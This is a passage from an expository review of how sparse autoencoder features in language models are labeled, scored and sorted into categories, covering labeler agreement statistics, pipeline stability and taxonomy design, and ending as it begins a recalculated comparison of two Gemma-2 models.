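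Absorption distorts shares of total activation more than feature counts. In a toy model by Chanin and colleagues, a general concept is present 25% of the time, and a specific one is present 5% of the time, always with the general one. If each concept has its own feature that fires with strength 1, the general feature accounts for 0.25 of every 0.30 units of activation, or 83%. After absorption, the general feature fires 20% of the time with strength 1, and the specific feature fires 5% of the time with strength 1.41. The general feature's share drops to 74%, although there are still two features and the model represents the same two concepts. Weighting by activation also gives the most influence to the dominant features, whose explanations are slightly worse on average.

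Plain counts are suitable for questions about the dictionary itself, such as whether it has any features for poison or how many labels a person would have to check. They can also support a comparison of two models if both share a dictionary, the researchers have merged duplicates, and the difference is larger than the variation between training runs. The share of activation is a better measure of how much of a model's activity concerns safety, if the models being compared read the same texts. For claims about what a model does, researchers need to weight features by their effect, such as how much the model's answers change when a whole category is switched off at once. Switching off one feature at a time could understate the effect, because another feature with nearly the same direction may still be active.

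## How far labelers and repeated runs agree

Category counts can change because retraining a dictionary gives it different features, or because labelers or pipelines label the same features differently. Researchers check for differences in labeling by giving the same features to several labelers or by running a pipeline more than once. Some of these checks found strong agreement and others found almost none, partly because they compared different things.

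Two labelers might both find the imaginary feature 20,417 easy to interpret and describe it similarly, but put it in different categories. The feature might also rank among the ten best-explained features in one run of a pipeline but not in the next.

| What the labelers or runs compare | Usual measure | What disagreement affects |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable a feature is | Correlation between scores | Which features pass a cutoff |
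| The wording of its explanation | Similarity of the texts | What the next labeler reads |
| Its category | Cohen's kappa | Category counts |
| Which features rank highest | Overlap between top-ten lists | Which features researchers study |

### Agreement on categories

When a category is rare, two labelers can agree on nearly every feature without agreeing on what belongs in the category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

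$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of features on which the labelers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each labeler assigned features to categories at random but kept the same number in each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

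Suppose two labelers go through the 200 features from the imaginary comparison of models A and B, looking for features about refusals.

| | Second labeler: refusals | Second labeler: other |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler: refusals | 2 | 5 |
| First labeler: other | 5 | 188 |

They agree on 190 of 200 features, or 95%. But each put only 3.5% of the features under refusals, so chance alone would produce an agreement of 0.035² + 0.965², or 93.25%. Kappa is therefore

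$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.9325}{1 - 0.9325} \approx 0.26$$

If the category had covered half the features, the same ten disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.90.

Both labelers counted seven refusal features, but they agreed on only two. Even with the same total, they could disagree about how two models differ. The first labeler's seven could be two from model A and five from model B, while the second's could be five from A and two from B. The first would then report that refusal features increased by 150% from A to B, and the second that they fell by 60%.

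Jin and colleagues saw a similar gap between two measures of agreement when they compared GPT-5 mini, the model that scored their explanations, with human judges. The model matched the humans 97.3% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, one answer was probably rare, at around 5% of the total.

### Agreement on scores

For scores on a continuous scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

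$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

The within term is how much one feature's score varies when the researchers repeat the measurement. If every feature's score stays the same each time, the ICC is 1. By a common guideline, values of at least 0.75 are good and values below 0.50 are poor.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the ICC from a limited number of runs. In its simplest form, with k runs, the estimate is

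$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{B - W}{B + (k-1)W}$$

where B is k times the variance of the features' average scores, and W is the average variance of a single feature's scores. The estimate is negative if W is larger than B. For example, suppose a pipeline scores three features, and a second run gives one of two results.

| Feature | First run | Second run, small changes | Second run, all scores lower |
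|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With small changes, the ICC is 0.86. When all the scores fall, it is −0.30, even though the features keep their order and an ordinary correlation would be 1. A low ICC can therefore mean that the features changed order, that all the scores shifted together, or both. Either problem can affect a pipeline with a fixed cutoff, but a researcher who only wants the best features can ignore a shift in all the scores.

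### Running the same pipeline again

The experiments in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested the reliability of four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used dictionaries for two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. Gemini Flash explained up to 267 features per experiment and scored the explanations. The researchers then changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

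- the text collection (the general web collections Pile and C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub)
- the draw of examples, with five random draws of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer (GPT-4o mini instead of Gemini Flash)
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
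|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection scores stayed largely consistent when the explainer changed, and paraphrasing the explanations had little effect on any score except fuzzing. The same model wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have made the scores more consistent. When GPT-4o mini wrote them instead, the ICC for purity on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46, while the ICCs for detection and simulation stayed at about 0.8 or higher.

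A feature's scores can legitimately differ between text collections, since the feature may respond to one thing in Wikipedia and another in computer code. That doesn't explain the disagreement between random draws from the same collection, where ICCs for simulation and purity were near or below zero.

Part of that result comes from scores shifting up or down together from one draw to the next. The average simulation score in the five draws was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. If the examples had been drawn independently for each feature, the random differences would have mostly averaged out over so many features, and the two models' averages would not have risen and fallen together. Each draw seems to have changed something for all features at once. One possible cause is a random number generator that started from the same value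 for every feature, like the one Chen found in Neuronpedia's scoring runs.

Correcting for this shift with the published averages and standard deviations raises the ICCs for simulation and purity only to about 0.1 or less, so the scores of individual features are still unreliable. Because of the shift, a minimum simulation score of 0.5 on Pythia would keep about half the features in the third draw and almost none in the fifth.

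### Pipeline choices and architecture

The study's main conclusion is that pipeline choices affect scores more than the autoencoder's architecture does. It compared three architectures and divided the variation in scores among five sources. Architecture accounted for 3% or less of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of score and model, and for 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus. The draw of examples accounted for about half of the variation in simulation scores and more than 60% of the variation in purity scores. For detection, the largest source was the text collection, at 60% on Pythia and 46% on Apertus. These figures come from the paper's full results, and a few differ from those in the main text. For example, the draw's share of the variation in Pythia's simulation scores is 50% in the full results and 59% in the main text.

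These shares seem to measure different things. The researchers could directly observe how a pipeline choice changed each feature's score. They couldn't match features across architectures, so the architecture share can reflect only differences between averages. The gap between the pipeline and architecture effects is much smaller when both are measured by averages. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three architectures and from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four text collections.

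If one paper reports a dictionary's score on Wikipedia and another reports a different dictionary's score on web text, the difference could come from the text. Comparing two models within a single run of one pipeline avoids much of this problem.

### Rankings and wording

Researchers often choose the best-explained features for closer study. To test whether the choice is repeatable, the study compared the ten highest-scoring features in each pair of runs. If A and B are the two lists, the overlap is

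$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The lift is J divided by k/(2N − k), which is approximately the expected value of J for two random lists of k features out of N. A lift of 1 means the lists overlap about as much as expected by chance. With lists of ten features out of 250, sharing one feature gives a lift of 2.6, and sharing nine gives 40.

After paraphrasing, the top-ten lists for detection had a lift of about 43, so they shared around nine features. Changing the explainer reduced the lift to 2.6 on Pythia and 6.1 on Apertus, or one or two shared features. The overlap was probably this low, despite high ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85, because the test used only 20 passages per feature, so scores moved in steps of 0.05 and many features tied. For simulation, repeated draws gave a lift of about 1, no better than picking ten features at random.

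Comparing the explanations doesn't reveal these problems, though it takes less work than repeating the scoring. One Pythia feature received nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations, in all five draws. Its detection score was always 0.65, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The study attributes this variation to the test passages, since the explanation barely changed.

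The reverse also happened, and it is more serious for category counts. One Apertus feature received a different explanation from each of the four text collections: headings and titles, physical properties of objects, attribution of statements, and assembly language code. A labeler could easily put these in four different categories. The detection scores were all between 0.60 and 0.65, and the simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82, so neither score showed how much the explanations differed.

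The standard measure, cosine similarity between the texts' embeddings, didn't show it either, averaging 0.84 for these four explanations. Over all features, the average across text collections was 0.84 on Pythia and 0.82 on Apertus. Explanations with almost nothing in common can score this high.

### The stability check and reporting checklist

The study proposes that researchers check stability before they interpret scores. They would repeat the evaluation several times while changing one factor, by default the random draw of examples, and calculate the ICC and the lift. An ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 is a reason to avoid comparing scores across papers, or to compare them only with caution. Five draws for Pythia took six hours and about 6,000 language model calls.

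The threshold for lift is lenient. When each list contains ten of 250 features, a lift of 2 means two lists share fewer than one feature on average. A researcher who plans to study particular features would want far more overlap.

The accompanying checklist asks papers to report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection
- how many activating examples they used and how they chose them
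- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

Both tools concern explanation scores, so a pipeline could pass the check and still assign the same feature to different categories on different runs. The study also used a fixed scorer and examined only one layer of each model, so it doesn't measure variation across scorers or across layers within a model.

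### Agreement among experts

Kim and colleagues asked experts to assign categories, though theirs describe how well the explanations work rather than what the features are about. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explained all 16,384 features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The DECODE tool splits the explanations into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates a consensus score:

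$$S = \frac{1}{E}\sum_k \frac{e_k - 1}{E - 1}\,w_k$$

E is the number of explainers, and e_k is the number with at least one phrase in group k. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, split equally among its phrases, and w_k is the total weight of the phrases in group k. If three explainers each write one phrase and all three phrases mean the same thing, the score is 1. If only two of the phrases mean the same thing, their group contributes ½ × 2 = 1 and the third phrase contributes nothing, so the score is 1/3.

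Three interpretability researchers then each spent about two hours with the tool. They assigned final categories by hand to 88, 85 and 106 features, and a classifier trained on each researcher's judgments labeled the rest of the dictionary.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern in the examples | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
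| Explanation misses a surface pattern, such as spelling | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Explanation misses the context, such as topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Concept split arbitrarily between features | 57 | 18 | 42 |

In all three results, between 45% and 51% of features are well explained. The results differ much more for rarer categories. Expert 2's total for missed surface patterns is 17 times expert 1's. The experts labeled only six and three of these features by hand, and classifiers labeled the rest. A "Safety" category that a classifier had learned from a handful of examples could vary just as much.

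Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, and the experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be in calling a feature well explained. But only 33 features had manual labels from more than one expert. If the kappas come from those features, both experts in a pair labeled only about 20 of them on average, which is too few for a precise estimate.

To check the labels, one member of the research team and Claude Opus 4.8 independently labeled the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. The team member then chose the final labels with access to the model's reasons. Against these final labels, the experts' manual labels had an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 across the five categories, and the classifiers' labels had 0.23 to 0.29. The tool was designed to show the experts ambiguous features, so the classifiers probably did better on the rest of the dictionary. Still,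 the similar totals for well-explained features don't show that the three results contain the same features.

Combining all three experts' labels raised the score for their complete results from around 0.4 to 0.62. Most of the improvement came from replacing classifier labels with manual ones, which added a net 158 correct labels. Majority voting on features that several experts had labeled added another nine.

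### More favorable results

Agreement was much stronger in other studies. In an early one, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) had ChatGPT label groups of similar word representations inside language models and judged its labels accurate. Researchers later cited this study to justify using language models as labelers. The groups came from clustering, though, so the result may not extend to sparse autoencoder features.

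Paulo and Belrose compared people and models on intruder detection, the task of finding the one passage in five that doesn't activate a feature. Over 56 features, the rank correlation between human accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 0.85. The ordinary correlations with human accuracy were 0.84 for Claude, 0.83 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. On 40 features, the correlation between two people was 0.87, while Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69.

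The human participants were Paulo and Belrose themselves, and in the two-person comparison they saw only three to five sets of passages per feature. Still, the results are good evidence that people and capable models find the same features easy or hard to recognize. They don't show agreement on what the features mean, because nobody had to name them. One person could recognize a feature's passages as product warnings and another as imperative sentences, and both would find the intruder. The correlations also don't capture overall differences in level, and people generally found the features more interpretable than the models did.

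Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result for categories in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. They sorted features from three open models into categories such as "positive behaviors", "negative behaviors" and "causal reasoning". GPT-4o first suggested categories for each feature from its most activating tokens and their context. Two experts, who could see the evidence and GPT-4o's suggestions, then assigned categories independently. They agreed on 84.2% of features, with a kappa of 0.79, and a third expert settled the rest.

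Because both experts saw the same suggestions, their agreement may partly measure how often they accepted them. Suppose each expert had copied a single suggestion for a random 89% of the features and guessed the rest in proportion to the size of each category. Both would have copied it for 0.89², or 79%, of the features, and their kappa would also be about 0.79. Nothing suggests that the experts worked this way, but the kappa alone isn't enough to rule it out. Mai and colleagues report no comparison with experts who worked without suggestions.

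### How labelers can agree and be wrong

Labelers can agree because a shared first impression anchored their judgment. In the DECODE sessions, one expert read the explainers' consensus before looking at the examples. For one feature, the consensus was "missing", so the expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches, and decided that the explanations needed revision. Later, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the label to well explained. This expert reversed two other labels in the same way. The other two experts formed their own interpretation first and showed no such effect. This is only an observation from three people, but Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show the evidence before the consensus.

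Language models can also share a bias without seeing each other's answers. In the main experiments by Mai and colleagues, which didn't involve feature labeling, nine models read 39 statements about the behavior of animals in two groups, 26 about one group and 13 about the other. For each group, 69% of the statements described good behavior, so they gave no reason to prefer either. When asked which group they wanted a teammate from, the models chose the smaller group 15% of the time on average, and none chose it more than 32% of the time. People chose it 46% of the time. Nine labelers with this bias would mostly agree on an answer that the evidence doesn't support.

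The DECODE study shows that explanations can score well automatically even when people reject them. For comparison with the experts, the researchers tried a rule that assigned categories from the tool's scores alone. Of the features with no coherent pattern according to the reference labels, the rule classed 58% as well explained and correctly identified only 10%. The experts, including their classifiers, correctly identified 67% to 87%. The explainers had written plausible descriptions of these features and the scorer had given them good enough scores, so adding another similar model might only have increased the apparent agreement.

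## How features are sorted into capability categories

A labeler can choose only from the categories in the taxonomy, so whoever writes the taxonomy decides part of the result in advance. The imaginary feature 20,417 will probably go under "Household advice" if the list includes that category, but under "Safety" if that is the closest match. Researchers build taxonomies in five main ways.

| Where the categories come from | What puts a feature in a category |
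|---|---|
| A list written in advance | A language model reads the feature's explanation |
| A list of domains, with test texts for each | The feature fires on texts about the domain more than on matched texts |
| A language model's summary of the labels | The feature's label, or the labels of texts that activate it |
| Clusters of features | Features fire in the same documents or have similar directions |
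| A very small dictionary | Each learned feature is itself a category |

### A fixed list

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, used a fixed list of eight safety categories: harmful content, deception, privacy leakage, inappropriate advice, emotional manipulation, bias, safety boundaries and moral judgment. They wanted to train models to refuse harmful requests by starting from directions related to safety, so they first selected the features whose average activation differed most between safe and unsafe responses. They then used a script to fetch each feature's explanation from Neuronpedia and ask Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, whether the feature was related to AI safety.

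This method takes very little computing power, but Qwen's only input was the stored explanation. Without the activating text or the feature's effect on the output, it could not detect explanations that were wrong or too broad. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic explanations can have poor precision.

The five example features have the explanations "Moral judgments and ethical considerations", "Personal and identifiable information", "Governance and ethics in research", "Data privacy and user consent" and "Legal considerations and regulations". These are all subjects a text can be about, and none mentions refusing a request. A consent form for a medical study might activate all five. The definitions make this harder to sort out, because "harmful content" covers both the features a safe model needs to detect violent or hateful content and features for generating it, which could make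 a model dangerous.

The selected features seem to matter as a group. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the activations of 50 of them by 2.5, the average toxicity of the model's replies to harmful prompts fell from 0.42 to 0.28. But they changed all 50 at once, so the result doesn't show whether Qwen put any particular feature in the right category.

### Domains with test texts

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, also started from a fixed list, but they used activations to decide which features belonged on it. They trained dictionaries on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and looked for features in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror. For each query about a concept, a language model wrote a second version that left the concept out and changed as little else as possible. For example, "revealing" became "modest attire" in a short description of a picture.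 A feature had to pass two tests:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{original queries that activate it}}{\text{original and rewritten queries that activate it}} > 0.75$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{original queries that activate it}}{\text{all original queries}} > 0.2$$

Suppose a feature fires on 30 of 100 original queries and on 5 of the rewritten ones. Its precision is 30/35, or 86%, and its recall is 30%, so it passes. The recall threshold is low because most features cover only part of a domain. A reasoning model then wrote explanations of the features that passed, and a simulation test scored them. The published collection has 1,758 features from five layers.

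These tests are much better evidence than a stored explanation, but they compare each query only with its own rewritten version, so a feature can pass and still fire on unrelated text. One feature that Weng and colleagues associate with pornographic websites responds to numbers such as 888 and 69, which Chinese adult sites use as code words. According to its explanation, it also responds to programming terms such as "namespace".

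The domains also reflect the choices of the people who defined them. One test query describes a persecuted member of a Christian group called the Almighty God Church. The taxonomy places this query under "politics", in the subcategory "cult", but someone else might have placed it under "religion".

Weng and colleagues give unusually clear evidence that the number of features in a category depends on the dictionary. They trained five dictionaries of 20,480 features on the same part of layer 17, varying only how many features could be active at once.

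| Features active at once | Safety-domain features | Average simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0 | none |

Every row of the table uses the same model. The last dictionary reconstructed the model's activations most accurately but had no safety-domain features. Weng and colleagues prefer the setting with the most features, which makes sense for a collection that people will search. But comparing models by their feature counts is risky, because a researcher could get almost any count by changing one setting.

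More features also didn't always mean more concepts. Weng and colleagues' map of adult-content features shows the label "Adult content tags" three times, along with "Chinese adult content tags". Some repetition is expected because the map combines features from several of these dictionaries. The map also includes "Women's social roles" and "Terms related to women", which few people would count as pornography from the labels alone.

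### Categories proposed by a model

Researchers can ask a language model to propose categories instead of fixing a list in advance. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, did this to summarize the kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. For each word, their autoencoder takes as input a numerical representation of the word in context and the probabilities that the two models gave it, rather than a model's internal activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the resulting features and checked its own labels, and the researchers corrected or discarded the bad ones. They then grouped the labels into broader "meta features" by clustering them and by giving a language model the whole list.

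Categories that a language model derives from the labels fit those labels well. This is useful for a readable summary, which is Tjuatja and Neubig's purpose. In a comparison, there is a risk that the model, because it is given the labels before it sets the category boundaries, will set them around differences that happen to appear in the sample. Boughorbel and colleagues, whose comparison of two Gemma-2 models opened this subject, also used a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to make their 30 categories.

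In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) grouped prompt labels instead of feature labels. They trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on the first layer of a small Llama model, using prompts that had produced harmful replies. Only 473 features were active enough to study, and 339 of those responded mainly to filler such as the word "here" in a fixed opening phrase. For each of the remaining 134, they collected the prompts that activated it most. These prompts had narrow labels such as "crimes motivated by race", which GPT-4.1 grouped into broader categories.

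Every one of the 134 features responded strongly to prompts from several categories. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the features are still partly polysemantic, but their method could produce this result even if each feature had a single meaning. A feature that fires on the word "police" would fire on prompts about drugs, fraud and violence that mention police, and would be assigned all three categories. Features in a model's first layer are especially likely to respond to single words. Whichever explanation is right, assigning only one category to each feature would have been arbitrary for all 134.

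### Clusters of features

Clustering uses language models only at the end. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues noticed that related features lie close together when plotted by direction. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Geometry of Concepts* on a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features fired in the same block. From these records they calculated a similarity for every pair of features, then used a standard algorithm to divide the features into a chosen number of groups.

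When the researchers divided the features into two groups, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. The researchers chose the number of groups in both cases, so neither number is more correct.

Researchers also choose how to measure similarity between features. Suppose feature A fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks, and feature B fires in only 10, all among those 100. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared blocks by the number in which the rarer feature fires, which gives 10/10 = 1. The Jaccard similarity divides it by the number in which either feature fires, which gives 10/100 = 0.1. The phi coefficient, an ordinary correlation between the two on-off records, is 0.30. So a specific feature might be grouped with a more general one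 under one measure but not another. Li and colleagues tried five measures and found the group for code and mathematics with all of them.

To check that the groups weren't an accident, the researchers clustered the same features by direction and compared the two results. The match was 954 standard deviations better than with shuffled labels. That rules out chance, but with so many features, even a loose match would be highly statistically significant. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reviews later work that found further structure, such as related concepts whose positions in activation space reflect how their meanings are related.

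Groups of features that fire in the same documents correspond more closely to kinds of text than to abilities. A feature for recognizing dangerous requests and one for refusing them would fire in the same conversations, so they would be grouped together. A feature for the polite phrases that surround a refusal might also be in that group.

### A taxonomy learned from activations

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, removed the sorting step by training dictionaries so small that each feature could serve as a category. They wanted a list of the things that reasoning models do while they work through a problem, such as planning, calculating or stating an answer. In outline:

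1. Nine models answered questions from a test covering many subjects. The training data contained 430,122 sentences of written reasoning.
2. The researchers averaged a model's activations over each sentence.
3. They trained dictionaries of 5 to 50 features on these averages, with three features active per sentence.
4. For each feature, the language model o4-mini read 100 of the sentences that activated it most and 100 random ones from its group. It wrote a title and a description, including what the category leaves out.

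A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, then helped to score each taxonomy in three ways. For consistency, it read a category's description and decided which sentences belonged. The score is the average F1 over all categories. For completeness, it rated from 0 to 10 how well sentences fit the categories they were in, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. For independence, it rated the similarity of every pair of categories from 0 to 10, and the score is the share of pairs that it rated below 5. The overall score is the plain average:

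$$S = \frac{1}{3}\left(\text{consistency} + \text{completeness} + \text{independence}\right)$$

To choose the number of categories, Venhoff and colleagues trained dictionaries of ten sizes at six layers of each model. The overall score tended to rise with the number of categories, so picking the highest score would have favored the longest lists. They looked for the point where adding categories stopped raising the score much, which is partly a matter of judgment. Across all the models, this point was at 10 to 20 categories, and the taxonomies they used have between 5 and 15.

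Part of the rise may come from the independence score itself, which can increase with the number of categories even when the lists are equally redundant. For example, if every category had exactly one duplicate and was otherwise distinct, a list of 10 categories would have 45 pairs, 5 of them duplicates, so its independence would be 40/45, or 89%. With 20 categories it would be 180/190, or 95%, and with 50 it would be 98%.

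The completeness score can also mislead, because it is an average and can be high even when some sentences fit no category. If nine sentences in ten fit perfectly and the tenth doesn't fit at all, the score is 0.9, the same as if every sentence scored 0.9. The researchers also rescaled the scores within each model, so that each model's worst setting was near 0 and its best near 1. Venhoff and colleagues cite these scores as evidence that the taxonomies of different models are equally good, but rescaled scores can't show that. They are only suitable for choosing a setting within one model.

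Venhoff and colleagues did more than most to check their categories. When they retrained a 15-category dictionary for one model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, with five random seeds, 93% of the features matched between runs, compared with about 30% to 42% for the large dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose studied. But they mention elsewhere that the directions within their dictionaries usually had cosine similarities near 1 with each other. If that was true here, even unrelated features could have passed the matching threshold of 0.7. Measuring the similarity of unmatched pairs would show whether this happened.

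A person also named that model's 15 categories from the sentences alone. Eight names agreed with o4-mini's, six agreed partly and one didn't. The person tended to name the subject ("Calculate physical properties"), while o4-mini named the function ("Applying Known Formulas"). Venhoff and colleagues consider the functional names more useful, but they had prompted o4-mini to identify a "precise cognitive function", so it would have named one even for a group of sentences that shared only a subject. The final taxonomy for this model has ten categories and comes from a different layer, so it isn't the one they checked for stability.

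### What a sound taxonomy needs

A taxonomy used for counting needs clear definitions, coverage of the features that matter, limited overlap between categories, and an "uncategorized" option. Repeating the assignments should give the same results, and the categories should differ in more than their names. Even ordinary features can make these requirements hard to meet.

Safe-SAIL would put a feature that fires on requests for sexual content under pornography. The list used by Wang and colleagues has no obvious place for it, since its definition of harmful content mentions violence, hate and discrimination, while "safety boundaries" covers refusals and content moderation. The feature could represent the topic, the act of asking for such material, or the model's coming refusal. A label such as "sexual content" fits all three, but testing the feature on four kinds of text would distinguish them.

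| Text | Topic feature | Request feature | Refusal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex scene in a novel | fires | silent | silent |
| Request for sexual content that the model fulfills | fires | fires | silent |
| Request for sexual content that the model refuses | fires | fires | fires |
| Request for bomb instructions that the model refuses | silent | silent | fires |

One feature that Weng and colleagues studied looks like a topic feature. It responds to explicit material in several languages. It also fired on the addresses of real pornographic sites when the researchers asked the model what each site was for, a question that doesn't call for a refusal. It barely fired on most invented addresses. Whether it belongs under "Safety" depends on the claim the category is meant to support, and it doesn't belong there if the claim is about refusals.

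A feature that fires on JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, could go under "Coding" or "Output formatting". Coding is the better choice if the feature also fires on Python, and formatting is better if it also fires on tables and bullet points. If it fires only on JSON, no further evidence would settle the choice, so the taxonomy needs a written rule. If fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in JSON and adds five such features, researchers would report a gain in coding under one rule and a gain in formatting under the other. Either rule is acceptable if the researchers choose it before they see the counts and state it alongside the result.

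Some features fit two categories, such as the one in Safe-SAIL labeled "Chinese adult content and gambling". Researchers can assign such a feature to both categories, split it between them by its share of activation, or set a rule for which category takes priority. If 40 of 200 features are assigned to two categories and the rest to one, there are 240 assignments, and the percentages add up to 120% unless the researchers divide by 240. Two papers that handle this differently can report different shares for identical features.

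The "uncategorized" option matters because many features show no coherent pattern, including more than 40% of the dictionary in the study by Kim and colleagues. Without this option, a labeler would have to assign thousands of such features to categories, and most would probably end up in the broadest ones. The small dictionaries of Venhoff and colleagues have no such option, since every sentence gets a category. In Safe-SAIL, most features fail the precision and recall tests. The size of the uncategorized group is also worth reporting, because a category can appear to grow only because the labeler became less strict.

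High agreement between labelers shows that they can apply the definitions, but not that two categories are really different. The ten-category taxonomy for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B includes both "Calculation Steps" and "Performing Calculation Steps". Their descriptions overlap, but the sentence that most strongly activates the second is "Now, perform the multiplication:", which announces a calculation without doing it, so the categories may differ in a way their names don't express. The problem would barely show in the independence score, because one similar pair out of 45 lowers it by only two points.

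A better test is to substitute one category for another. Venhoff and colleagues used a direction for each category to steer a base model, which hasn't been trained in step-by-step reasoning. For two pairs of models, steering with the appropriate category closed about 77% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, while steering with a random category closed only 20% to 28%. So the categories differ in their effects, at least on average, but the test doesn't compare the two calculation categories with each other.

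### Whether human words fit

Even a taxonomy that meets all these requirements might use the wrong concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Some machine concepts have no human name, and those that seem familiar probably differ from ours in detail. Their example is a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. "Sentiment neuron" was a reasonable name, but it implies that the neuron responds to sentiment as people understand it. People like to find human concepts in machines, and they may stop looking for differences once they have a familiar word. Hewitt and colleagues would give the neuron's concept a new word, as a reminder that its meaning is still unknown.

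The same problem affects a category called "Safety". Readers know what the word means for people and may assume that features in the category contribute to safety. A name such as "texts that mention danger" would be less likely to mislead them.

The evidence that machines have concepts of their own comes mainly from games. In 2016 AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that top players found very surprising, and researchers later extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. Both systems played better than any person. Language models learn from human writing, so many of their concepts may be closer to ours. The base64 and JSON features that researchers find, for example, have ordinary names. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between machine and human concepts to widen as models become more capable, but they concede that existing words could probably describe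 any machine concept if the description were long enough. A full explanation may therefore describe a strange concept that a short label or a category can't.

A category can be useful without matching any natural division in the model. A library has to put a book about the history of chemistry on one shelf, and readers can find it there even though another shelf would have been just as reasonable. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar practical approach, sorting 15,934 papers about language models by 14 capability domains and 91 narrower skills drawn from research on human cognition. Six of the domains appeared in fewer than 2% of the papers, which is useful to know when planning research.

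Fang and colleagues state that the taxonomy is not a model of how language models work inside, and that its domains may overlap. They also wrote rules to exclude misleading matches. For example, a paper doesn't count toward the "attention" or "memory" domain if it uses the word as a technical term for part of a computer system rather than for the human ability. A taxonomy of features needs similar rules, because firing on the word "reasoning" isn't enough to make a feature a reasoning feature.

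Coarse human categories work well for finding features to study, since a researcher who opens the "Safety" group and finds a feature that responds to toaster manuals can skip it. When the features in a group are only counted, nobody checks them individually, so irrelevant ones like this are included in the total.

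## A published comparison of two models, recalculated

Boughorbel and colleagues compared two Gemma-2 models using all the steps described so far: learned features, labels written by a language model, a taxonomy and a count. The paper reports its results as percentages, but with enough detail to recover the number of features behind each one. These numbers are small; for example, the reported 151.7% increase in instruction following is a change from two features to four.

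One of the models is Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's chat model with 9 billion parameters. The other is the same model after further training with Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which uses a dataset of preferred and rejected answers to make the preferred ones more probable. Meng, Xia and Chen report in their *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* that the training took about 100 minutes on eight processors.

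The SimPO version scores higher on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Part of its lead disappears when the site adjusts for style, such as answer length and formatting. Boughorbel and colleagues wanted to know whether SimPO had improved the model's abilities or only its presentation.

### An indirect comparison

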